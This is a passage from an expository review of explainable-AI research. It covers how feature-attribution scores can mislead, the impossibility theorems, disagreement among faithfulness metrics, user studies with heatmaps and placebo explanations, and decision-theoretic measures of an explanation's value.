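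Haufe and colleagues want researchers to ask what people need to know and state it as a formal problem before designing a method. Researchers would then prove results about the method and test it on data with known answers, leaving secondary qualities such as robustness until last. Haufe and colleagues cite work by Karimi and colleagues on advice for changing a decision, which defined the problem as finding the smallest effective action in a causal model. This definition showed that a general solution requires complete knowledge of the causal relationships, which people rarely have. A formally stated problem can still be the wrong one, as the example of the two genes shows, and Haufe and colleagues recommend checking each formalisation with the people it is meant to serve.

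### Scores that are true of the model

One defence of the methods is that the scores in Example A are all true of the model, and the mistake is to read them as facts about the disease. The gradient of −0.71 correctly measures how the output changes when feature 2 changes and feature 1 is held fixed. The model does use feature 2, since its accuracy would fall from 97% to 87% without it.

Freiesleben and König list "XAI methods can be wrong" as their seventh misconception. They defend SHAP and LIME against researchers who tricked these methods, arguing that the difficulty lies in interpreting the scores. They do not mention suppressors, but the difficulty there is also one of interpretation, so their defence applies to suppressors too.

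Haufe and colleagues would reply that even the phrase "uses a feature" is unclear, since the output in Example B is independent of a feature with a weight of 1. Both sides can be right. The weight describes how the output changes if only this input changes. A developer who wants to delete unused inputs needs to know this, and Haufe and colleagues mention this use themselves. The statistical association property concerns whether the feature carries information about the target, which is what the doctor in the flu example needs to know.

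*True to the Model or True to the Data?* by Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) shows that the same choice arises within SHAP. To measure a feature's contribution, SHAP has to fill in values for the features it treats as unknown. The interventional version fills them in as if they were unrelated to the known features, while the observational version uses values that typically accompany the known ones. If a model uses waist size but doesn't use body mass index, the interventional score for body mass index is zero, but the observational score is nonzero because the two measurements are correlated.

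Chen and colleagues compared the versions on two tasks. In the first, they trained a model on records from a lending company and reset each applicant's features to the average one by one, in order of their scores. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional scores. This result was almost guaranteed, because for a model of this kind the interventional score is the change that resetting the feature produces. The second task, which is more informative, used real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. Ranking the genes by observational scores found more of the 40. But even the observational version does not measure association with the target, since Wilming and colleagues show that it also gives the suppressor in Example A a non-zero score.

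An importance score can accurately describe how a model responds to inputs that never occur in real data. Ewald and colleagues imagine a dataset in which feature 2 is an exact copy of feature 1, and neither is related to the target. A model that subtracts one from the other always outputs zero on this data. Shuffling feature 1 breaks the match, and the model's average squared error rises from 1 to 3. Permutation importance therefore gives feature 1 a score of 2, although the feature never affects a prediction on real data. Freiesleben and König accept that developers may want to know how a model responds to impossible inputs, for example when debugging it. For most other purposes, they think methods should test models only on the kind of data the models were trained for.

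Results on images also make the scores harder to defend as descriptions of what a model has learned. In *Feature salience* (2026), Clark, Oliveira and colleagues added watermarks to pictures and found that five attribution methods gave the marked areas more importance regardless of how the models had been trained. According to Haufe and colleagues, this happened even when the training pictures had no watermarks. The scores could still be accurate, because a network may react to a bright mark it has never seen before, but they would be poor evidence that it had learned to rely on watermarks.

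### Two models with the same scores

Even when an importance score is used only to understand the model, it can leave a simple question unanswered. Suppose a bank scores applicants on income alone. An applicant who earns £40,000 scores 50, and the average is 40. Because income is the only feature, SHAP gives it the whole difference, +10. Income would get the same +10 whether the bank's score rose with income or dipped between £40,000 and £45,000, so the applicant can't learn from it whether a small raise would help.

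Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general version of this for methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline average. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. For any two ways a model might respond to small changes in a feature, there are two models that respond in those ways but for which the method gives the feature the same score. So if a rule based on the score detects one behaviour with a certain probability, it wrongly flags some model with the other behaviour at least as often, which makes it no better than guessing in the worst case.

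The theorem assumes a class of models flexible enough to include functions made of several straight pieces, a condition neural networks easily meet. It doesn't apply to the bank's original formula, because the scores do show how a plain weighted sum behaves. It also doesn't show whether the worst case is common. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on eight standard datasets and used attribution scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Simple gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method did badly on images.

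They propose deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on changed inputs. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to find out whether a model responds to small changes in ten features, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%, provided its output cannot change too abruptly. For the applicant with the £40,000 income, a handful of runs would be enough.

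### Methods that disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often run into conflicts between attribution methods. They also compared six methods on four datasets. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP ranked the regions very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and another gradient-based method had a correlation of 0.001 across pixels. For a neural network that predicted reoffending, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for some defendants.

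Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of answers, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know. Yet nearly all the data scientists interviewed understood that LIME and SHAP produce different quantities that can't be compared. They still expected the methods to agree on which features ranked highest, although the two correctly give different rankings even for the bank's loan formula.

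*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) concludes that a disagreement between methods is informative only if they computed the same quantity, with the same baseline and the same way of changing the inputs. Most reported disagreements don't meet this condition, and agreement would have been surprising. Krishna and colleagues' figures therefore show how often someone who asks only which features are important will get an answer that depends on the choice of software, but not how often any method is wrong.

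The answer can also change when the method stays the same. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove a limit on ranking features so closely correlated that equally good models rank them in opposite orders. No ranking of such features can at once reflect each model accurately, stay the same after retraining, and order every pair of features. In their example, a lender retrains a credit model 20 times on the same data, changing only the random numbers used in training. SHAP may rank income first in about half of the models and the debt-to-income ratio first in the rest. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

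Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the SHAP scores of at least 25 models and reporting a tie between features when their order is unstable. This suits a researcher who wants to know which features help to predict loan default. But a lender refuses an applicant using one particular model, and the averaged scores might show a tie even if that model relied almost entirely on income.

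## Whether scores for an explanation's properties predict understanding

Researchers grade explanation methods on properties such as stability, faithfulness and brevity. Averaging SHAP scores over many models, for example, makes them more stable. A program can score these properties without anyone reading an explanation. The resulting scores are proxy metrics, meaning that they stand in for an explanation's usefulness. If explainability means insights that lead to understanding, a proxy metric is evidence of explainability only when people understand more from explanations that score higher, and researchers have rarely checked whether they do.

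### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) divided evaluation into three levels, and many later authors have adopted its terms.

- Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers compute a proxy metric, such as the number of tests in a decision tree.
- Human-grounded evaluation involves real people and a simplified task. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, say what change to an input would alter the model's output, or use an explanation to predict the output, which is called forward simulation.
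- Application-grounded evaluation involves experts who do their real work, such as doctors making diagnoses. Researchers measure whether the explanations improve the results, and ideally compare them with explanations that people have written.

The bank from the loan example could count the reasons in its refusal letters, which requires no human participants. It could ask volunteers to read a letter and predict whether the bank would lend to an invented applicant. Or it could test whether its loan officers catch more mistaken refusals when they have the explanations.

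Each level costs more than the one before. Doshi-Velez and Kim think evaluation without people is most appropriate after experiments with people have validated the type of model or explanation. They also allow it when a method is at an early stage or when experiments on people would be unethical. To connect the levels, they suggest a large table with a row for each real task, a column for each method, and people's performance in the cells. Patterns in the table could show which properties of an explanation matter for which tasks. But every cell would need its own experiment, which they admit would be expensive.

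### How researchers test faithfulness

Faithfulness is the property researchers test most often. In a removal test, a program deletes the inputs that an explanation marks as important and records how far the model's output falls. A large fall counts in the explanation's favour. In a keeping test, the program deletes everything except the marked inputs and checks whether the output stays about the same.

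Most models cannot run with an input missing, so a removal test has to replace it with something, such as an average value or a grey patch. A photograph with grey patches is unlike anything in the training data, and the model's output may fall for that reason. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) reports that the results of one common removal test depend heavily on what replaces the deleted pixels.

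Retraining tests avoid this problem. Researchers delete the marked inputs from all the training data and train a new model, which learns to work without them. If the new model is much less accurate, the marked inputs must have contained information that the others lacked. But this tests the new model rather than the one being explained.

Suppose the bank's records list both yearly and monthly income for each applicant, and its model uses only the yearly figure. A faithful explanation marks yearly income as important. It passes the removal test, because replacing that figure with the average changes the score. But it fails the retraining test, because a new model can learn just as much from monthly income.

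A method that always marked the least important inputs would pass the randomisation test, because its choices would change with the model's parameters, but it would do badly on the removal test.

The removal and keeping tests can also disagree with each other. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this with a model that has four inputs and outputs 20 when all of them are present. Removing input 1 alone lowers the output by 12. For inputs 2, 3 and 4 the falls are 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations each mark two inputs as the most important:

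| Inputs marked | Output without them | Output with only them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 6 |

The explanation that marks inputs 3 and 4 ranks first on the removal test, because the output falls furthest without them. The one that marks inputs 2 and 3 ranks first on the keeping test. A third test compares each importance score with the effect of removing that input alone. The explanation that ranks first on this test has scores of 12, 3, 2 and 1, so it marks inputs 1 and 2. A different explanation can rank first on each test because the inputs interact. Input 1 makes a large difference when the other three are present and very little when only input 2 is. The removal and keeping tests would always rank explanations in the same order for a plain weighted sum like the bank's original formula.

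Shanklin and colleagues do not think that only one of these tests is right. Marking two inputs as important could mean that the output depends on them, or that they are enough to produce it, and the tests check different claims. Which claim matters depends on how people will use the explanation.

Their main example comes from American law, which requires lenders to state the principal reasons for refusing credit. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with a method related to SHAP that compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The method assigns 2 each to the short history and the heavy use, so a letter with two reasons names missed payments and enquiries.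 Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by the full 4. If the bank had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the letter would give them no reason to check it.

Ranking facts by the effect of changing each one alone would not always work either. If two facts are each enough to trigger the same penalty, changing only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would appear in the letter.

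These disagreements also occur with real methods. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Tomsett and colleagues found that popular faithfulness metrics correlate only weakly, and that the method that scores best on one often scores worst on another. The paper recommends reporting several metrics along with their disagreements. This is more honest than reporting one, but a bank with five conflicting scores still can't choose until it knows what its explanations are for.

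### Benchmarks without a ground truth

The third misconception Freiesleben and König list is that benchmarks don't need a ground truth. Counterfactual explanations illustrate the problem. According to Stefanowski, many programs that generate these explanations search for the change to the input that scores best on a formula combining criteria such as changing few features. If such a program beats older ones on the same criteria, that shows the search worked, but not that the criteria matter to anyone.

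The lack of a ground truth also limits what a fair comparison can show. *XAI-Units* (2025) notes that most metrics compare feature attribution methods only roughly and don't measure how good any of them is. The method that scores highest could therefore still be useless.

Freiesleben and König suggest that researchers could measure how well a method serves a purpose, or give up benchmarks and judge explanations qualitatively. Many researchers instead create artificial data in which they know the relevant region, and measure how much of it an explanation covers. The known region is the right answer about the data, but not necessarily about the model, which may have learned to use something else, such as a suppressor variable. A reader could also learn nothing from an explanation with a perfect score.

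### An experiment with 100, 85, 70 and 55% correct heatmaps

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews six earlier studies of whether more faithful explanations help people. In three, participants saw explanations that were either right or clearly wrong, for example while classifying birds with an AI's help. Wrong explanations made people perform worse, but perhaps only by changing how much they relied on the AI. The other three studies compared real explanation methods on images and found little agreement between metric scores and people's performance. In one, by Colin and colleagues, more correct explanations went with worse predictions on some datasets. But people can often classify a picture without an explanation, and the methods differed in appearance as well as correctness.

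Baer and colleagues designed a task in which general knowledge would not help. They recruited 200 people online who lived in the UK or the US and had at least a bachelor's degree. Each participant saw a series of jagged line graphs and predicted whether an AI would assign each one to class A or class B. The researchers made each 200-point graph by adding a random zigzag to a 30-point feature, which was a peak for class A and a valley for class B. The zigzag had peaks and valleys of a similar size, so participants could not easily pick out the one that mattered.

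A heatmap coloured part of each graph to show what the AI's decision was based on. It didn't show what to look for there, so participants still had to discover that a peak meant class A. The researchers used no real AI. They had fixed each classification when they made the graph, so they knew exactly which region was relevant.

The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. For one group, the highlighted region matched the relevant region completely. For the other three groups, they shifted it sideways so that it covered 85%, 70% or 55% of the relevant region. The shift for 70% was only nine points. The heatmaps otherwise looked alike, with the same amount of visual noise.

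Participants practised on 20 graphs and learned the AI's answer after each one. They then saw 20 more graphs with heatmaps but without the AI's answers, which they had to predict. The main measure was the share they predicted correctly, and guessing would give 50%. Afterwards they described the AI's rule in their own words and rated the explanations.

| Correctness of heatmap | Participants | Average accuracy | Participants who stated the rule correctly |
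|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%, and significantly lower at 70% than at 85%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Accuracy was an estimated 6.6 percentage points lower at 85%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 14.8 points lower to 1.7 points higher.

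With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 graphs correctly, while many of the others did little better than guessing. When the heatmaps were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 right. Less correct heatmaps seem to have reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

Some people who could predict the AI's behavior could not explain it. Of the 23 accurate participants in the first group, 12 stated the rule correctly, nine named something else and two reported no pattern. The other 11 may have found the rule hard to put into words, or may have learned to use the heatmap without understanding the rule. Ylikoski counts both prediction and explanation as signs of understanding, but testing only one would have given a different result from testing only the other for almost half of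 the accurate participants.

Baer and colleagues suggest that once heatmap correctness falls below a threshold somewhere between 70% and 100%, further errors make little difference. They found that people's accuracy hardly changed between 70% and 55% correctness, and they could rule out a further loss of ten points or more. But people with 70% correct heatmaps were already within five points of guessing, so another ten-point loss would have left them doing worse than chance. The results may therefore show only that accuracy had little room left to fall, and an easier task might reveal a difference between 70% and 55%.

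The experiment has other limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. Every group had a heatmap, so nobody can tell whether the 70% heatmaps were useless or drew people away from the right region. The only kind of error was a sideways shift of one block, whereas real attribution methods can make many kinds of errors. The rule was also simple. Finally, the imaginary AI was always right, so a correct explanation of the AI was also correct about the data. If a real model had learned a false pattern, a correct explanation of the model would be wrong about the data.

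### What a small gain in faithfulness is worth

In this task, the benefit of a higher correctness score depended on the starting score. Raising correctness from 70% to 85% raised users' accuracy by eight points. A method that improved by the same 15 points, from 55% to 70%, would have scored much better on a benchmark, but its users would still have been close to guessing.

Papers on new methods sometimes report gains much smaller than 15 points, which are very hard to test in experiments with people. With about 50 people in each group, Baer and colleagues could not determine whether people's accuracy differed between the 85% and 100% groups. If accuracy varied as much between people as it did in those two groups, a similar study would need more than 1,300 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference.

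Small gains may still matter, because the estimated loss between 100% and 85% was almost as large as the loss between 85% and 70%. The percentages in this experiment also don't convert into scores on a removal test, which measures faithfulness in another way. But a small gain on a proxy metric is not enough to conclude that people would understand a model any better. The experiment does support the weaker use of such metrics to reject explanations that are badly wrong, provided that the metric can identify them.

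### Satisfied users and placebo explanations

Asking people whether they understood is easier than testing them, but in the heatmap experiment their answers were least informative when the explanations were poor, which is when a developer would most need a warning. In the group with fully correct explanations, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. The share was 40% in the group at 70% correctness and 37% in the group at 55%, although both groups were close to guessing. Ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy when the heatmaps were fully correct, and in most cases hardly at all when they were not.

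Research on empty explanations began long before explainable AI was a field. In a 1978 study by the psychologists Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz, someone asked people at a copying machine to let them go first. Some requests came with a real reason, such as being in a rush, and others with what the psychologists called a "placebic" reason, an empty one such as having to make copies. The empty reason worked about as well as the real one, and better than no reason, when the favour was small, but it did not help when the favour was larger.

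Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, cite this study as a famous demonstration that explanations can make people falsely believe they understand a system. The study is indirect evidence of this, because the psychologists measured whether people agreed to a request. In a small but more relevant study, Eiband and colleagues (2019) found that placebo explanations in a nutrition app increased perceived trust about as much as real ones.

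In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) argue that researchers set too low a standard when they compare their explanations with no explanation. They expected almost any coherent text to satisfy users more than no text. To test this, they had online workers solve up to ten practice chess puzzles and then five test puzzles without help. After a wrong move in practice, a program recommended the best one. One group received only the recommendation. A second also received a placebo explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous." The third received a useful explanation, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn."

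The researchers scored each puzzle as 1/√(moves × seconds), so someone who needed two moves and 30 seconds got 0.129.

| Explanation | Practice score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Placebo | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Useful | 0.126 | 0.129 |

People who had received useful explanations did significantly better on the test than people who had received placebos. But the three groups did not differ significantly in how satisfied they were, and the useful-explanation and placebo groups did not differ significantly in how well they thought the program explained its moves. The questionnaire alone would not have shown that the useful explanations helped.

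However, placebos were no more satisfying than no explanation, so the results do not support the paper's reason for rejecting the usual comparison. Shymanski and colleagues suspect that the explanations annoyed people by briefly blurring the rest of the screen. They also predicted that placebos and useful explanations would be equally satisfying, and they treat the lack of a significant difference as support for this. But with 32 and 35 respondents, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

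The performance scores give a better reason to include a placebo group. During practice, people who received placebo explanations did significantly better than people who received no explanation, although the placebos told them nothing new. A researcher who had compared only useful explanations with no explanation during practice might have credited the content with an effect that any text would have had. Researchers still need the group without explanations, because the advantage of useful explanations over no explanation in the test was not statistically significant.

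This study is only loosely about explaining AI, because the researchers wrote the explanations themselves, which taught chess tactics rather than how a model worked. The researchers also left 44% of the test attempts out of the analysis, including all the unfinished ones.

Asking people which explanation they prefer has a similar weakness. Stefanowski reports a survey with 148 responses in which people chose the best of several heatmaps for pictures of animals. They often chose heatmaps that highlighted the body parts they had expected to matter, such as a zebra's stripes. If the model had recognised the zebra by the grass around it, a heatmap of the stripes would still have looked right to them.

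### Three remedies

Sokol and Vogt propose testing the parts of an explanation system separately before testing the whole system in the setting where people will use it, much as software engineers test each component before the finished program. One part is the algorithm that extracts information from the model, and researchers can use metrics to check whether that information is correct. Another is the presentation, such as a chart or a conversation, which researchers have to test with people.

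This would help researchers find out why an explanation failed. More than half of the people with fully correct heatmaps predicted fewer than 16 of the 20 graphs correctly. Since the heatmaps were already correct, a better algorithm could not have helped these people, but better instructions or a different display might have. Sokol and Vogt also point out that a correct but ineffective explanation wastes effort, while an effective but incorrect one can do harm.

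They would not require a user study for a new algorithm that produces a familiar type of explanation, such as counterfactuals, because researchers have already tested that type with people. This is hard to reconcile with their warning that results from user studies often do not carry over to other settings. The counterfactual that would have led the 58-year-old applicant to wait two years was a familiar type of explanation and correct by the bank's formula, but it would still have been bad advice.

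After reviewing 11 surveys of the field, Gipiškis and Kurasova designed an evaluation card, a short form that researchers would publish with any new metric. Researchers would state which property the metric measures, at which of the three levels, and under what assumptions. They would also describe when the metric fails, how it relates to other metrics, and how a method could get a good score without being any better. In a completed card for a removal test on images, Gipiškis and Kurasova warn that a method could score well by marking pixels whose removal makes the picture look unnatural.

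The same example shows that the form needs a field for whether high or low scores are better. The test measures the area under a curve of the model's confidence as pixels disappear. If confidence collapses quickly, the area is small, so a low score should be good, but the card describes a method that causes such a collapse as getting a high score. More seriously, the validation field covers stability and agreement with related metrics, but not whether the score predicts anything people can do, so a metric with a complete card could still be irrelevant to understanding.

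Moshkovitz and colleagues propose a way to fill this second gap. They want researchers to treat each proxy metric's usefulness for a particular task as a hypothesis, and to test it with people before letting the metric replace further experiments on that task.

For example, the bank might suppose that shorter refusal letters help applicants plan a successful new application. It could give similar groups of people letters with one, three or six reasons, ask each person for a plan, and test the plans with its formula. If shorter letters led to better plans, the bank could use length to compare new explanation methods without repeating the study. An auditor could not rely on the same result, because a shorter letter is more likely to leave out a rule about age.

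Doshi-Velez and Kim had already justified proxies mainly by earlier validation with people, but the newer proposal is clearer that a metric validated for one task may be useless for another. The evaluation cards help to expose a weakness in this proposal, which is that the link between a metric and human performance may break once researchers start designing methods to score well on it. A method designed to produce the shortest possible letter, for example, would leave out the reasons entirely. Researchers would therefore have to repeat the experiment with people from time to time, and Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that validated metrics cannot fully replace such studies.

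### Papers that do not need a user study

Freiesleben and König list the belief that every paper on explanations should include an experiment with people as their sixth misconception. They distinguish between what counts as an explanation of something, which conceptual and mathematical work can answer, and which explanations are good for a particular person, which requires studies with people. They add that researchers need some theory to decide which explanations are worth testing, because the number of possible explanations is unlimited.

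There is also a practical reason not to require a user study in every paper. Many researchers would run small ones, and even 50 people per group could not determine the effect of a 15-point difference in correctness. Others would choose tasks that participants can do without the explanation, as some of the image studies did. Such results would add to the confusion that user studies are supposed to reduce.

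Doshi-Velez and Kim's principle that an evaluation should match the claim is more sensible than a single rule for all papers. Under it, researchers who claim that their heatmaps help doctors understand a model need to test the heatmaps with doctors, or use a metric that earlier studies with doctors have validated for the same task.

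## Measuring an explanation by the decisions it improves

Researchers who test heatmaps with doctors must choose what to measure, and they need a rough idea of how much improvement was possible. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Hullman, Guo and Ustun (2025) use decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, for both. They measure an explanation by how much it improves people's decisions in a stated task, and compare that improvement with what a perfect reasoner could achieve from the same information. This is the most exact attempt so far to include an explanation's purpose in the measure of its quality. They also ask anyone who proposes a new explanation method to name a task the method improves and describe how people would use the explanation in that task.

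### A biopsy decision

A decision problem has four parts:

- the actions a person can choose from
- the possible states of the world, one of which is true, although the person doesn't know which when choosing
- a utility function, which gives a score to every combination of an action and a state
- a prior, which is the probability of each state before the person learns anything about the case.

To make this a task they can score, researchers also need data on how often each piece of information occurs with each state.

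In one of Hullman and colleagues' examples, a doctor must decide whether to do a biopsy. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose 30% of patients have the disease. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and not doing a biopsy scores 0.5 either way.

1. With no information about individual patients, the doctor has to treat them all alike. Doing a biopsy on everyone scores 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3 on average, and doing none scores 0.5. The best score is therefore 0.5.
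2. With full information, the doctor does a biopsy on the sick patients only, which scores 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65.
3. Now suppose the doctor sees only an explanation that flags 80% of the sick patients and 10% of the healthy ones. Out of all patients, 24% are sick and flagged, 7% are healthy and flagged, and the other 69% have no flag.
4. A flagged patient has a 0.24 / 0.31 ≈ 77% chance of being sick, so a biopsy is the better choice. For a patient without a flag the chance is 0.06 / 0.69 ≈ 9%, so the doctor should leave them alone.
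5. The average score is 0.24 × 1 + 0.07 × 0 + 0.69 × 0.5 = 0.585.

The flag adds 0.085 to the best possible score, which is more than half of the 0.15 that full information would add.

### Three values of an explanation

Hullman and colleagues define three quantities, two of which researchers can calculate before showing an explanation to anyone. Both calculations assume an ideal reasoner who knows how often each set of input features occurs with each state, updates probabilities correctly, and always chooses the action with the highest expected score.

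The theoretic value of an explanation is the ideal reasoner's average score with the input features, minus the best score from the prior alone. If the patients' records determined every diagnosis, it would be 0.65 − 0.5 = 0.15. Despite its name, this value depends on the records, not on any particular explanation of them. It is the most anyone could gain by telling the patients apart. If it is close to zero, an explanation can help little with the task, and researchers can skip the user study.

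The human-complementary value measures how much the input features would add to the score of an ideal reasoner who already knew people's unaided judgements. Suppose the doctor, unaided, flags 80% of the sick patients and 10% of the healthy ones. An ideal reasoner could score 0.585 from the doctor's judgement alone, so the records could add only 0.065. Hullman and colleagues calculate both values for estimating a house's price from its age, number of bedrooms and building material. These features reduce an ideal reasoner's average error by 24.2 percentage points, but by only 9 points if the reasoner already has a person's estimate.

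The behavioural value is measured in an experiment, as the average score of people who see the explanation minus the average score of people who have all the same information except the explanation. It can be negative if the explanation misleads people, and it can also be larger than the theoretic value. For example, a doctor who used to biopsy everyone scored 0.3 and would gain 0.285 by following the flags. But the doctor could get most of that gain without any explanation, since just stopping all biopsies would raise the score to 0.5.

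The ideal reasoner's score is hard to estimate when the input is text or an image. Every review or X-ray is different, so a program that memorised the past cases would look like a perfect reasoner. Hullman and colleagues therefore group similar cases and check that the score holds up on data they set aside. They warn that people in an experiment should see the same grouped information, because someone who reads the full text may notice a detail that the grouping removed and beat the supposed maximum. In the experiments they reanalyse, however, participants saw the full texts.

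### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing

Hullman and colleagues prove that an explanation is worthless to an ideal reasoner who already has the input features and the prediction, if the method uses nothing else to produce it. The proof relies on a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in 1953, but the idea is simple:

1. The method applies a fixed rule to the features and the prediction.
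2. The ideal reasoner has both, and so already knows what the explanation will be.
3. Seeing it therefore changes none of the reasoner's probabilities.
4. With the same probabilities, the same action is best, and the average score stays the same.

Suppose the flag in the biopsy example appears whenever a measurement on the patient's scan is above 50 millimetres. A doctor who reads 62 millimetres on the scan already knows the flag will appear, so seeing it adds no information about the patient. The flag was worth 0.085 only because the doctor had not seen the scan.

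Economists call such an explanation a garbling of the information it came from, because it can lose some of that information but cannot add any. The model's prediction is also a garbling of the features, so an ideal reasoner who already has the features gains nothing from it either. Guo, Hullman and two colleagues had already made the point about explanations in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024).

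It follows that LIME, SHAP and similar methods can improve a decision only if people use the information in front of them imperfectly, which here includes not knowing how the model works. The ideal reasoner knows how the bank's loan formula responds to every possible application, so they learn nothing from being told that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. The refused applicant has never seen the formula, so this can be new information to them even if their reasoning is sound. Explanations can therefore still be useful under the theorem, but researchers should be able to say what their users don't know or can't work out, and how the explanation makes up for it.

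Hullman and colleagues describe two such users. One perceives the features imprecisely, and may find it easier to judge a case from a few importance scores than from a whole medical record. The other has the right probabilities but sometimes picks the wrong action, for example when short of time. This person could compare the highlighted features with their own idea of what matters, and rely on the prediction more when the two agree. Someone who knows nothing about the subject can't make this comparison, and could benefit only from an explanation that directly stated something like the chance that the prediction is correct.

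The theorem does not apply when the model has information that the person lacks. If a diagnostic model used laboratory results that the doctor couldn't see, an explanation that mentioned them could help even an ideal reasoner.

### Fake hotel reviews and random heatmaps

In the 2026 revision of their paper, Hullman and colleagues apply these measures to earlier experiments. The largest effects come from *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018), in which online workers tried to tell genuine reviews of Chicago hotels from fake ones. Each worker judged 20 reviews, and each group of 80 workers had a different kind of help. The model was a weighted sum of the words in a review. One kind of help was a heatmap that shaded the ten words with the largest weights. Another showed the most similar genuine review and the most similar fake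 one from the training data.

| What people saw with the review | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| Model's prediction | 61.9% |
| Prediction and examples | 69.7% |
| Prediction and heatmap | 72.5% |
| Prediction and a statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

The model alone was right 87% of the time. Half of the reviews were fake, so a person who ignored the text would be right half the time. With 1 point for a correct answer, the theoretic value is therefore at least 0.37, and the task easily passes the first check. Hullman and colleagues put the behavioural value of heatmaps at 0.10 and that of examples at 0.08.

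Lai and Tan also showed some people the prediction with a heatmap that shaded words at random. The random heatmap's behavioural value was 0.07. It contained no information about the review or the model, yet it provided at least 70% of the benefit of a real heatmap.

The probable reason is that any heatmap made people more willing to follow the model. They agreed with it on 73.4% of reviews when they saw random heatmaps and on 78.7% when they saw real ones. Lai and Tan take this difference as a sign that the real heatmaps were useful beyond a placebo effect. But following an 87% accurate model more often raises accuracy even if people choose at random when to follow it. Someone who did so on 73.4% of reviews would be right 0.734 × 0.87 + 0.266 × 0.13 ≈ 67% of the time, and someone who did so on 78.7% would be right 71% of the time. This four-point difference is slightly larger than the three-point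 gap in accuracy between the two kinds of heatmap, so people need not have learned anything from the shaded words.

If the real heatmaps had helped people judge the predictions, people should have rejected the wrong ones more often. In all five groups that Lai and Tan compared, people agreed more with correct predictions than with wrong ones. The difference was statistically significant only in the group that read about the model's accuracy and the group with random heatmaps.

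People followed the model more when they were falsely told it was only 50% accurate than when they were told nothing about its accuracy. The imperfect reasoners that Hullman and colleagues describe change how they decide only when they have evidence for doing so, but many of these participants evidently did not.

A random heatmap gives no insight into a model, but it scores well on behavioural value whenever the model is better than the people using it. Researchers can correct for this within the framework by comparing real explanations with random or placebo ones instead of with none, which reduces the measured value of the heatmaps from 0.10 to 0.03. They should also report results separately for cases where the model is wrong, because people who simply defer to the model more will do worse on those.

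### Where the model is no better than people

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) observed that earlier experiments found benefits from explanations only when the AI alone was more accurate than the people it advised, even after they saw its explanations. In one experiment, people's estimates of house prices were wrong by $331,000 on average. With the model's help, their average error fell to $232,000, but the model's own error was $200,000, so using its estimates directly would have been more accurate.

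They therefore chose tasks in which people and the AI were about equally good. In one, around 100 people per group decided whether each of 50 beer reviews was positive or negative. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews, and people without help on 82%. People who saw the AI's prediction and confidence reached 89%. Those who also saw the words LIME marked as important reached 88%.

These explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Highlights that one of the researchers chose by hand made no significant difference either, which suggests that LIME's inaccuracy was not the main problem. In Hullman and colleagues' reanalysis, the behavioural value of the explanations was also near zero.

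Making explanations more convincing does not seem to help people make better decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 people who saw only an AI's prediction were more accurate than the AI. The proportion was similar for people who also read a neutral explanation, and lower for those who read explanations written to persuade.

Sometimes it may be better not to show people the AI's advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared AI advice with explanations to a procedure that combines independent judgements from people and the AI. The procedure was more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons. Among expert dermatologists, it raised accuracy by three percentage points, while adding explanations to the AI's advice brought no improvement. The procedure did worse on Lai and Tan's fake reviews, where people's own judgements were little better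 than guesses.

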